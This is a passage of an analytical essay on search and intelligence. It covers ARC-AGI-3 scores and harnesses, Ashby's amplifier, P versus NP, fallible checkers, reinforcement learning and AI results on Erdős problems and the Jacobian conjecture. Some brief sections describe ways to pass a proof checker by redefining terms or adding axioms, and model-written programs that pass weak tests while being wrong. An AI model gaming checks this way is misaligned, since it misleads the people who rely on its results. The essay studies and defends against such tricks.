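| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.75 out of 15, or 31.7%. A second rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%, so that high efficiency on early levels can't make up for missing the last one.

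The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives the example of a system that earns 1% because it takes 100 actions where a person takes 10. On the official leaderboard it would earn nothing, since the foundation stops each run at five times the human count to save money.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions, so it penalises brute force in the game but not inside the system. A system can consider a million plans between two moves without losing a point, much as an agent under Legg and Hutter's measure can try its divisions internally.

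### Search programs and language models

The best entries in a trial competition in the summer of 2025 relied on search, not on a language model. StochasticGoose, which came first with 12.58%, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, so it wasted fewer tries on the rest. Blind Squirrel scored 6.71% by mapping the screens it had seen and how they connected. Despite its name, it was a guided search, because its earlier results affected where it went next. The foundation says that both explored as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination by chance. The trial used only three hidden games, so these scores are not comparable with later ones.

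Language models scored very low at first but improved within months. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

| System | When reported (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | |
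| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal. He also reports that Tufa Labs, which had built StochasticGoose, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Competition entries face tighter limits than commercial models and must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours.

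The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember. On the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move, so it has to work out again why it made the last one. The Provider Adapter avoids this by keeping the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and it also condenses long histories. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways, and were 3.66 times as fast. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness. So the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% didn't come from more tries.

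In 2024, a higher score took o3 172 times the computation. By contrast, Astra's score on the Standard harness rose from 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" to 62.7% at the maximum setting, while the cost of the run fell from about $50,000 to $26,000.

OpenAI had complained about the official setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and its history condensed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowing general settings available to every customer. That distinction seems right, because memory is useful for any long task. But the foundation also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same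 conditions. It is a mistake to compare scores across the two setups, as TNW admits its launch coverage did when it set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%.

### Efficient in moves, expensive in dollars

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. It now thinks efficiency still distinguishes people from brute-force programs, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules.

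People rank above Astra on cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas human players received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed. Most of that pays for their time. The foundation estimates that the electricity to power a brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra is more efficient with moves, so neither ranks above the other on both measures.

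Some of the money may pay for private search. In a separate test that allowed Astra to run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness on the same idea. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. This is generate-and-check search in which the candidates are theories of the game, and the model can reject a wrong theory without using an action if earlier play already contradicts it. Their 99% score is self-reported, covers only the easier public games, and comes partly from replaying low-scoring games with another model and keeping the better result.

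This search is hard to call blind, because each failure helps the model revise its theory, as it would for a scientist. ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's competition had already gone further. It described loops of proposing and improving programs and claimed that "refinement is intelligence". Taken literally, this would make the cumulative Weasel program intelligent, since it only refines a string. The claim is more plausible for a system that also has to discover what counts as an improvement, as a player of ARC-AGI-3 must.

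The foundation itself released a much simpler program that also scores 100% on the public games, by replaying recorded human moves. This is Block's lookup machine on a practical scale, and nobody would call it intelligent. Handmade strategies can be almost as specialised. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

The foundation therefore never reports public scores on its official leaderboard, and it made the private games different from the public ones. Like the size limit that Block's critics proposed, these precautions rule out some ways of producing a good result, which makes the result better evidence of intelligence. Counting every action in a game, including wasted moves, goes further because it makes failed tries part of the behaviour being tested. ARC-AGI-1 didn't test this, since a finished grid doesn't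 show how many rules a program tried.

### Moving the goalposts

Critics accuse ARC's designers of moving the goalposts. They say that when systems do well on one version, the designers release a harder one and deny that success on the old one showed general intelligence. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

The designers reply that they are measuring the gap between AI and human abilities, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize adds that declining to call Astra AGI was consistent with its statement at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people deal with.

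This is a good defence of the response to brute force in 2020. Chollet's definition had always excluded skill that came from built-in knowledge, so removing the puzzles that brute-force programs could solve enforced an existing rule. The defence is weaker for cost per task, which is a reasonable condition but a new one. The 2019 formula didn't include computation, and the foundation made cost a standard part of its reports only after o3 had done well by spending heavily.

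At least one change made the test easier. In March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that under the original rules, the human baseline was the second-best of ten players and a system got no bonus for beating it. By April the foundation had lowered the baseline to roughly the middle player among those who finished and allowed scores of up to 115% on a level. The published score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%.

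A series of tests like this also needs a result that would end it. Chollet offered one in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, releasing new tests is legitimate as long as untrained people can pass them. ARC-AGI-4 may not meet this condition, because Faisal says it targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. If only unusually inventive people can solve them, the critics will be right, because the foundation will be asking more of machines than of most humans.

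## What the proposer and the checker each contribute

A score on ARC, like a chess rating, measures a whole system, but the proposer and the checker in a generate-and-check system may not deserve equal credit for its answers. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave almost all the credit to the checker. In his 1956 article "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", reprinted with an introduction in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he argued that people of ordinary ability could build a machine to solve problems beyond any human intellect, and that they could start immediately.

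### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Ashby compared the project to the history of muscle power. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves for their heaviest work, but the great gain came from the steam engine, which lets one stoker drive a whole factory. An intelligence amplifier would likewise take in a little intelligence and put out a lot.

The raw material would be random. A child who doodles might write cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 signs, a random string of that length has a 1 in 50^13 chance of being this equation, so finding it is a 73-bit problem. Ashby calculated that if someone recorded the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air as binary digits, the equation would appear more than 100,000 times a second. Nobody calls the child a mathematician, because it doodles false equations just as readily.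 With training, the child will produce fewer equations. Ashby concluded that new ideas are easy to produce, and that a genius is remarkable for "the discrimination with which the possibilities are winnowed".

The amplifier therefore needs only a random source and a device that stops it when the right condition occurs. Ashby had built a small one, the Homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine drew new settings from a random table of about 300,000 combinations. Ashby supplied the table without knowing which combinations would work. He proposed applying the same design to an economy. The designers would specify, for example, fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would search for a way of organising society that met these conditions.

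Ashby expected critics to say that such a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, and so can't outdo the designer. He replied that selection can happen in two stages. Someone who needs a plumber and picks Green over Brown, the only two he knows of, makes a one-bit choice. When his secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, that one-bit choice has led to a 15.6-bit one.

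The example shows that a small choice can set off a larger one, but the knowledge behind the larger choice came from whoever compiled the directory. To that extent the critics are right, as they are about the Weasel program, whose checker contained the whole sentence. The economic machine has no directory. Its checker holds three numbers and its random source contains no knowledge, so the rest has to come from trying possibilities. "Selection" can mean recognising a good answer when it turns up, or picking it out without going through the others. Ashby's design can do the first and uses time to make up for lacking the second. His measure in bits doesn't show this because, like Yudkowsky's optimisation power, it doesn't count tries.

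Ashby worried about how long the search would take. A problem with 1,000 components and 100 possible settings for each has 10^2,000 combinations, too many for any machine to try. If the components can be set one by one, like the dials of a lock that clicks when each dial is right, 100,000 trials are enough, which at one per second takes little more than a day. He had reason to think that many real systems can be divided this way some of the time. That assumption is optimistic for an economy, where a change in wages also affects prices and employment.

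Ashby declined to discuss whether the machine would really be intelligent, saying "we have problems and we want answers". This is the output criterion in its plainest form. By step 2 of the three-step argument, a noisy vacuum tube wired to a meter is not intelligent, whatever it eventually finds.

### P versus NP

Ashby's design is useful only where recognising an answer is easier than finding one. P versus NP, the central open question of computer science, is whether some problems are unavoidably like this. In *Knowledge, Creativity and P versus NP*, Wigderson (2009) defines P as the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP as the problems for which it can efficiently check a supplied solution. "Efficiently", like "fast" in Smith's definition, means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

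Finding a name in a 1,000-page phone book is in P. Repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle and discarding the half without the name takes about ten steps. Packing suitcases into the boot of a car is in NP because it is easy to check whether they all fit. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding an arrangement that works, and 100 suitcases can be loaded in about 10^158 orders. Yates, in *On the Mathematical Problem of Human Creativity*, uses a jigsaw of clear blue sky as an example of such a problem, because it takes a very long time to put together and almost no time to check.

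Every problem in P is also in NP, because a reliable method for finding solutions guarantees that they are right. The question is whether the two collections are the same. Suitcase packing is as hard as anything in NP. Computer scientists can translate the search for a proof of a given length into a list of suitcase sizes, and an arrangement that fits translates back into a proof. An efficient packing method could therefore be used to find proofs efficiently, and to solve every other problem in NP efficiently too. Problems with this property are called NP-complete, and thousands are known.

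Wigderson treats P versus NP as the precise form of the question of whether creativity can be automated. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came after three centuries of attempts and filled 200 pages. Wigderson estimates that it might fill 20,000 pages in formal logic, which a simple program could check in a second. If P = NP, there is a short program that, given any mathematical statement and a page limit, quickly finds a proof within that limit if one exists. Similar programs would find drugs that meet a list of requirements, or theories that fit a set of data. Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* describes such a world as one in which "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart".

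If P = NP, some efficient program solves the packing problem, and nobody would have to invent it because Levin search would eventually reach it. The search's slowdown relative to that program is the same for problems of every size, so an almost blind search through all programs would itself count as an efficient method for every problem in NP. The slowdown could still make it useless in practice.

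Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, gives evidence from problems where the known fast methods stop exactly where doing better would prove that P = NP. Suppose an employer wants the smallest team that covers n skills. A simple method, which keeps hiring whoever adds the most missing skills, needs at most ln(n) times as many people as the best team, or about seven times as many for 1,000 skills. A fast method that guaranteed to improve on this limit by any fixed percentage would prove that P = NP. No problem has ever been found to cross such a border, which Aaronson compares to "an invisible electric fence".

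The mathematician Doron Zeilberger also thinks that P and NP differ, but in *Opinion 76* he objects to the argument from creativity. He calls it "human chauvinistic bravado" to find P = NP unlikely because a simple program couldn't have the creativity of someone like Wiles. *Zeilberger on why P differs from NP* (2006) answers that creating something good seems to take much more effort than appreciating it, for algorithms as well as people, so the argument doesn't set people above machines. This version of the argument is better, and it allows that machines could be as creative as people.

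The difference between finding and checking is also why it is wrong to say that the checker holds the intelligence. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and publishes only the product. As Wigderson points out, the product completely determines the primes, so the two contain the same information. A checker that knows the product can test any proposed factors with one multiplication. But if factoring is as hard as most experts believe, knowing the product is almost no help in finding the factors. The checker then has all the information that identifies the answer, but finding it still depends almost entirely on the proposer or on a very large number of tries.

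P ≠ NP would rule out only a method that is efficient on every case of an NP-complete problem. It would still allow proposers that do well on the cases people care about, and mathematicians evidently do find some proofs. The connection with creativity also depends on having a fast and exact check, and many tasks have no fast check at all. Wigderson thinks that scientists and engineers could specify such a check more often than they do, but he admits to "pushing our luck" when he extends the idea to novels and sonatas.

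### Checkers that make mistakes

Even where a quick check exists, it may be wrong. In that case, more tries don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right, as in the earlier example of a bicycle lock with a fallible checker. The table shows how this share depends on the proposer and the checker if the checker accepts every right answer.

| Proposals that are right | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts one wrong answer in a million |
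|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

When right answers are rare, the odds that an accepted answer is right are roughly the share of proposals that are right divided by the checker's false acceptance rate. Making the proposer right ten times as often therefore improves reliability as much as making the checker accept a tenth as many wrong answers. A mediocre checker can be good enough for a good proposer but useless for one that guesses blindly. Running the same check twice doesn't help if it makes the same mistake both times.

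In an early study of this problem, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested programs that language models wrote for tasks from two standard collections. They used the tests supplied with each task as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through a larger set of hidden tests. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the supplied tests because they contained only whole numbers.

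Weaker models produced more of these false successes. For some of them, accepted programs were correct less often than programs that GPT-4o, then a leading model, wrote in a single try, so even unlimited tries would not have let them match it. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. For all four models in that comparison, the best number was five or fewer, even if tries were free. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, and on the hard tasks that remained, an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. Much of the gap between models came from tasks with poor tests, so it reflected the quality of the checkers as well as the models.

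*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* has since expressed the ceiling as a general formula. In mathematics, researchers have instead turned to better checkers, above all Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, confirms that each step of a proof follows from the rules. When OpenAI announced AI results on ten open problems in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Lean certificates removed the need to trust the model. Mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem and judge whether the result mattered.

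Errors can arise when a formal statement doesn't capture the intended problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a search program that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 formal statements of problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The program settled nine statements. In one of these problems, however, the word "density" had several possible meanings, and the program disproved one version and proved another while a third remained open. Lean had checked all the reasoning correctly, but its check couldn't establish which version Erdős had meant.

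A searcher can also pass a checker by changing the question. A submission might redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or add the conjecture itself as an axiom. The organisation that develops Lean wrote a program called Comparator to block such tricks. It compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, permits only three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

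A correct answer can still mislead people about what the proposer contributed. According to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists them, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, but other people had written the proofs.

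### How much a language model adds as a proposer

The title of *Large Language Monkeys* understates the model's ability by comparing a model that answers the same question repeatedly to monkeys at typewriters. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% on the first try and 56% within 250 tries, when the best system limited to one try fixed 43%. In many of the experiments, each doubling of the number of tries added about the same number of percentage points. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they can be used to estimate what the proposer and the checker each contributed.

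Suppose that fixing a fault takes 100 characters of code. A keyboard with 95 characters can produce 95^100 strings of that length, so finding one particular string takes 657 bits. If a billion different strings would all fix the fault, the difficulty falls to 627 bits. For a model that succeeds once in 250 tries, only 8 bits remain for repeated tries and the checker to supply, so the proposer supplies about 99% of the total. That share depends on the comparison with random typing, though. Much of the model's contribution is the ability to write code that runs at all, which a programmer would take for granted.

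Some systems combine a language model with an evolutionary loop like the one in the Weasel program. In December 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, in which a model receives some of the best programs found so far and writes a new variation. A computer runs and scores each variation, and the good ones go into later prompts. After about a million samples, FunSearch found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The previous record was 496. The researchers gave the model little information about the problem. They regarded the model as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea, and found that the choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code. Without a model, the method becomes genetic programming, an older technique that changes programs at random and produces many that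 don't work.

In 2025, Novikov and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested reduced versions of the successor system, AlphaEvolve, on two kinds of problem: multiplying tables of numbers in fewer steps, and fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. One version always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far, which amounts to repeated sampling. Another used only a small language model, and a third left background information out of the prompts. All three did worse than the full system, so in these tests the model and the loop both mattered. AlphaEvolve also needed only thousands of samples where FunSearch had used millions, a thousandfold reduction, or about 10 bits. A better model was one of the main changes between the two systems.

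*Simple Baselines Are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) casts doubt on how much the loop contributes. It compared evolutionary systems with simpler methods, including independent repeated sampling, on mathematical bounds, AI agent design and machine-learning competitions. The simpler methods did as well or better in all three. For the mathematical bounds, performance depended mainly on the search space and on the expert knowledge in the prompt. Similarly, in the 2020 ARC competition, Wind's 142 functions had already put many of the answers within reach of the search. Dividing the credit between proposer and checker therefore leaves out the person who defined the search space, who deserves some of it.

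The two findings are compatible because the value of a loop depends on how well earlier scores guide the search and on how good the model's first ideas are. A strong model may also try and revise ideas within one long answer, leaving less for the surrounding software to do. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a similar result for conjectures about integer sequences. Adding helper agents and a permanent memory did not raise the success rate above that of a basic agent, and neither did adding a library of 476,000 papers.

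### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Since late 2024, developers have also built generate-and-check search into training. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and let it attempt problems that a program can check. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The trained models score much higher, but researchers disagree about whether the training gives them new abilities or only makes them quicker to use the ones they had.

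The dispute depends on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. For example, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight across both runs, so its score rose from 13% for one run to 17% for pass@2.

The ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one on 10% of its tries and the harder one on 1%. After training, it solves the easier problem on 90% of its tries and never solves the harder one.

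| Tries per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 50 | 69% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Trained models solved more problems on the first try, but as the number of tries, k, rose to the tens or hundreds, their base models overtook them on all the mathematics tests. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. They also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that this kind of training makes rare successes frequent but adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and can even reduce the range of problems a model can solve. Learning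 from a stronger model's answers did widen the range.

With enough tries, a base model might guess the right numerical answer. To test this, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 primary-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Computer programs that pass a whole set of tests are also unlikely to be guesses. The researchers acknowledge that random text would contain every correct solution if k were astronomically large, which is step 1 of the three-step argument. Their evidence is interesting because the base models needed only 128 or 1,024 tries.

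Several groups have replied. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for longer and on a wider variety of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed every time. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct, and found that trained models then stayed ahead as k increased. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, blamed a common training method for reinforcing solutions that were already likely. They gave more reward to unlikely correct proofs, which improved results at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. There is good reason to expect this, because if a model fails every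 time, the checker never gives a reward and there is nothing to reinforce, but practice on easier problems may raise the model's chances enough for a first success.

These replies show that the pattern isn't a law of reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero had already shown by learning strong chess from random play. But the replies don't establish that an ability was absent beforehand. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time, so a score of zero may only mean that success is rare.

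Whether training made the models in the original study more intelligent depends on the criterion. If intelligence is the range of problems a system could ever solve, they became slightly less intelligent. By Newell and Simon's definition they became more intelligent, because they generated likely solutions earlier. Their definition is more useful for long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time will complete all of them about once in a million tries. If training raises its success rate per step to 95%, it will complete them 36% of the time. For practical purposes, the model has gained the ability to finish the task, even though it could already do each step some of the time.

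### What more attempts bought on the Erdős problems

A fair comparison of proposers needs a fixed checker, a fixed budget and problems whose answers nobody knows. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI released such a test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes its 68 conjectures, all open in August, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and importance. Some open problems require an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found in July 2026. Most require a proof of a general statement, so a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.

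Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets and different software, and it solved three more.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
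| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of the number of edges in certain graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture solved. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The total was eleven times the cost of the benchmark run for two and a half times as many solutions, and one of the three extra conjectures, conjecture 1, was actually solved in that run. Astra disproved it for $405, but Astra's prices weren't yet public, so the software undercounted its spending and let it exceed $300. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this and moved the disproof to the additional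 attempts.

Astra could reliably solve conjectures 74 and 126, since it succeeded on all ten attempts. On a first inspection, its solutions contained three distinct arguments for each conjecture. Repeated attempts helped with conjectures 548 and 571, where two of three attempts failed. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures, about three each, all failed. But if Astra can solve a conjecture one time in three, it will still fail three times in a row 30% of the time, so more attempts may solve some of the 56.

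All five models had the same checker, Lean, so the checker can't explain why only Astra succeeded. The models could also use Lean while they worked, and its error messages could show them which parts of a proof had failed. But Lean also makes the proposer's job harder, because a model may find a correct argument and still fail the test if it can't express that argument in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

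To disprove Conjecture 1, Astra had to propose an argument that covers infinitely many sets. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every subset has a different sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property with a smaller maximum. Erdős, who began asking in 1931 how small the maximum can be, conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^n. A computer can easily search for individual sets, but no finite list of them would refute the conjecture. Astra's disproof uses a sequence of matrices to show that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

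By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The count doesn't show how much the solutions were due to better proposals and how much to a larger number of proposals.

People chose these questions, not the proposer or the checker. Erdős was as famous for posing problems as for proving theorems, and Bloom picked 68 of his problems out of 652. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

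## The Jacobian counterexample and how it was found

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a formula on X that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic had released in June. This famous result came with almost no information about budgets, prices or failed attempts, all of which Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark recorded two months later. Nobody doubts that the formula is correct, but people disagree about what kind of search produced it, which can be only partly inferred from the formula.

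### The conjecture and the map

A polynomial map moves points by formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which a map scales a tiny region around a point. A negative value means the region is also mirrored, and zero means the map flattens it. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

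The mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a determinant guarantees that the map never sends two points that are very close together to the same point. The conjecture implies that the map never does this to distant points either, so a single map that does would refute the conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, titled after Alpöge's post, reports that the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

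Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

| | (0, 0, −1/4) | (1, −3/2, 13/2) | (−1, 3/2, 13/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + xy | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 4 + 3xy | 4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
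| First coordinate | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 |
| Second coordinate | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 |
| Third coordinate | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The determinant takes longer to check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it within a day using Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), also verifies that the three points have the same image and that the map has no polynomial inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case is still open. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports neither a proof nor a counterexample, after its author spent a month discussing the problem with chatbots.

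### Why brute force looks hopeless

The mathematician Terence Tao gave a reason to doubt that anyone could have found the map by brute force in a post on his blog, What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree 7, meaning that its longest term multiplies seven variables together. A general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. The determinant could have degree 18, and a polynomial of that degree has 1,330 coefficients. All of these except the constant term must be zero, so 360 free numbers have to satisfy 1,329 equations. (Some copies of the post print 1,299 equations, which is a slip in the arithmetic, and 120 coefficients, which is the number for one polynomial instead of three.)

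The equations here are closely related, so they can have a solution even though a system with more than three times as many equations as unknowns would normally have none. Dividing x by a number t, and multiplying y by t and z by t², multiplies the three outputs by t², t and 1/t respectively. A search limited in advance to maps with this symmetry would involve choosing 26 coefficients instead of 360, and satisfying 36 equations instead of 1,329. There would still be more equations than unknowns, but a modern computer might well be able to solve them.

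Most of Tao's post explains why the cancellation happens. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear expression, so three different pairs multiply to the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic expressions in each pair have no root in common, the three pairs stay distinct when the cubic changes slightly. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each such pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs. Tao then restricted the map to a three-dimensional set of such pairs and showed that this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He could verify this last step by calculation, but he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

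The mathematician David Speyer published a more visual account two days later. From a point outside a parabola, one can draw two tangent lines to the curve, and some other curves allow three. A map that slides points along these tangent lines therefore sends several starting points to the same place. Its determinant isn't constant, but a suitable change of variables cancels the part that varies. According to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), only finitely many conditions then remain, and Alpöge's map comes from the simple choice −3w² + 4w for one coordinate of the curve. The mathematician Gallagher had published an infinite family of counterexamples the day after Alpöge's post.

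These explanations show that a person or a model with the right idea could have built the map without searching through many candidates. But people worked them out after seeing the answer, so the explanations don't show that Claude Fable 5 had that idea.

### The case for brute force

The physicist Andrzej Odrzywołek took the opposite view from Tao. In *Diversity of EML-type operators* (2026), he claims that brute force could have disproved the Jacobian conjecture many years ago, "but no one tried hard enough". He sees the recent AI counterexamples as evidence that scientists neglected brute force, not that artificial general intelligence is emerging. He also claims, more broadly, that new knowledge always comes from "brute-force search in disguise", with the explanation usually added afterwards.

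His best historical example is a conjecture by Leonhard Euler, which implied that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by direct computer search that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

There are only about 18 million ways to choose four whole numbers below 144 if order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed. A computer that tested a thousand of these a second would finish in about five hours, so the search needed no theory about where the answer might be.

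Odrzywołek also used an exhaustive search to find a single operation, e^x − ln(y), that can build every function on a scientific calculator from the number 1. He tried candidate operations and then the formulas each could produce, and carefully checked the promising ones by other means. He also reports that computers now take 10 milliseconds to substitute all 4.3 billion standard single-precision numbers into an equation, which is 90,000 times as fast as the 15 minutes it took in about 2004.

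Odrzywołek reports no search for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and doesn't estimate how long one would take. Some of his evidence suggests that brute-force search would have difficulty finding one. He had worked on brute-force methods since 2009, and for a decade they only rediscovered known results. He also describes an identity that takes 23 symbols in his notation as "far beyond direct enumeration reach", and Alpöge's three formulas would take about 90.

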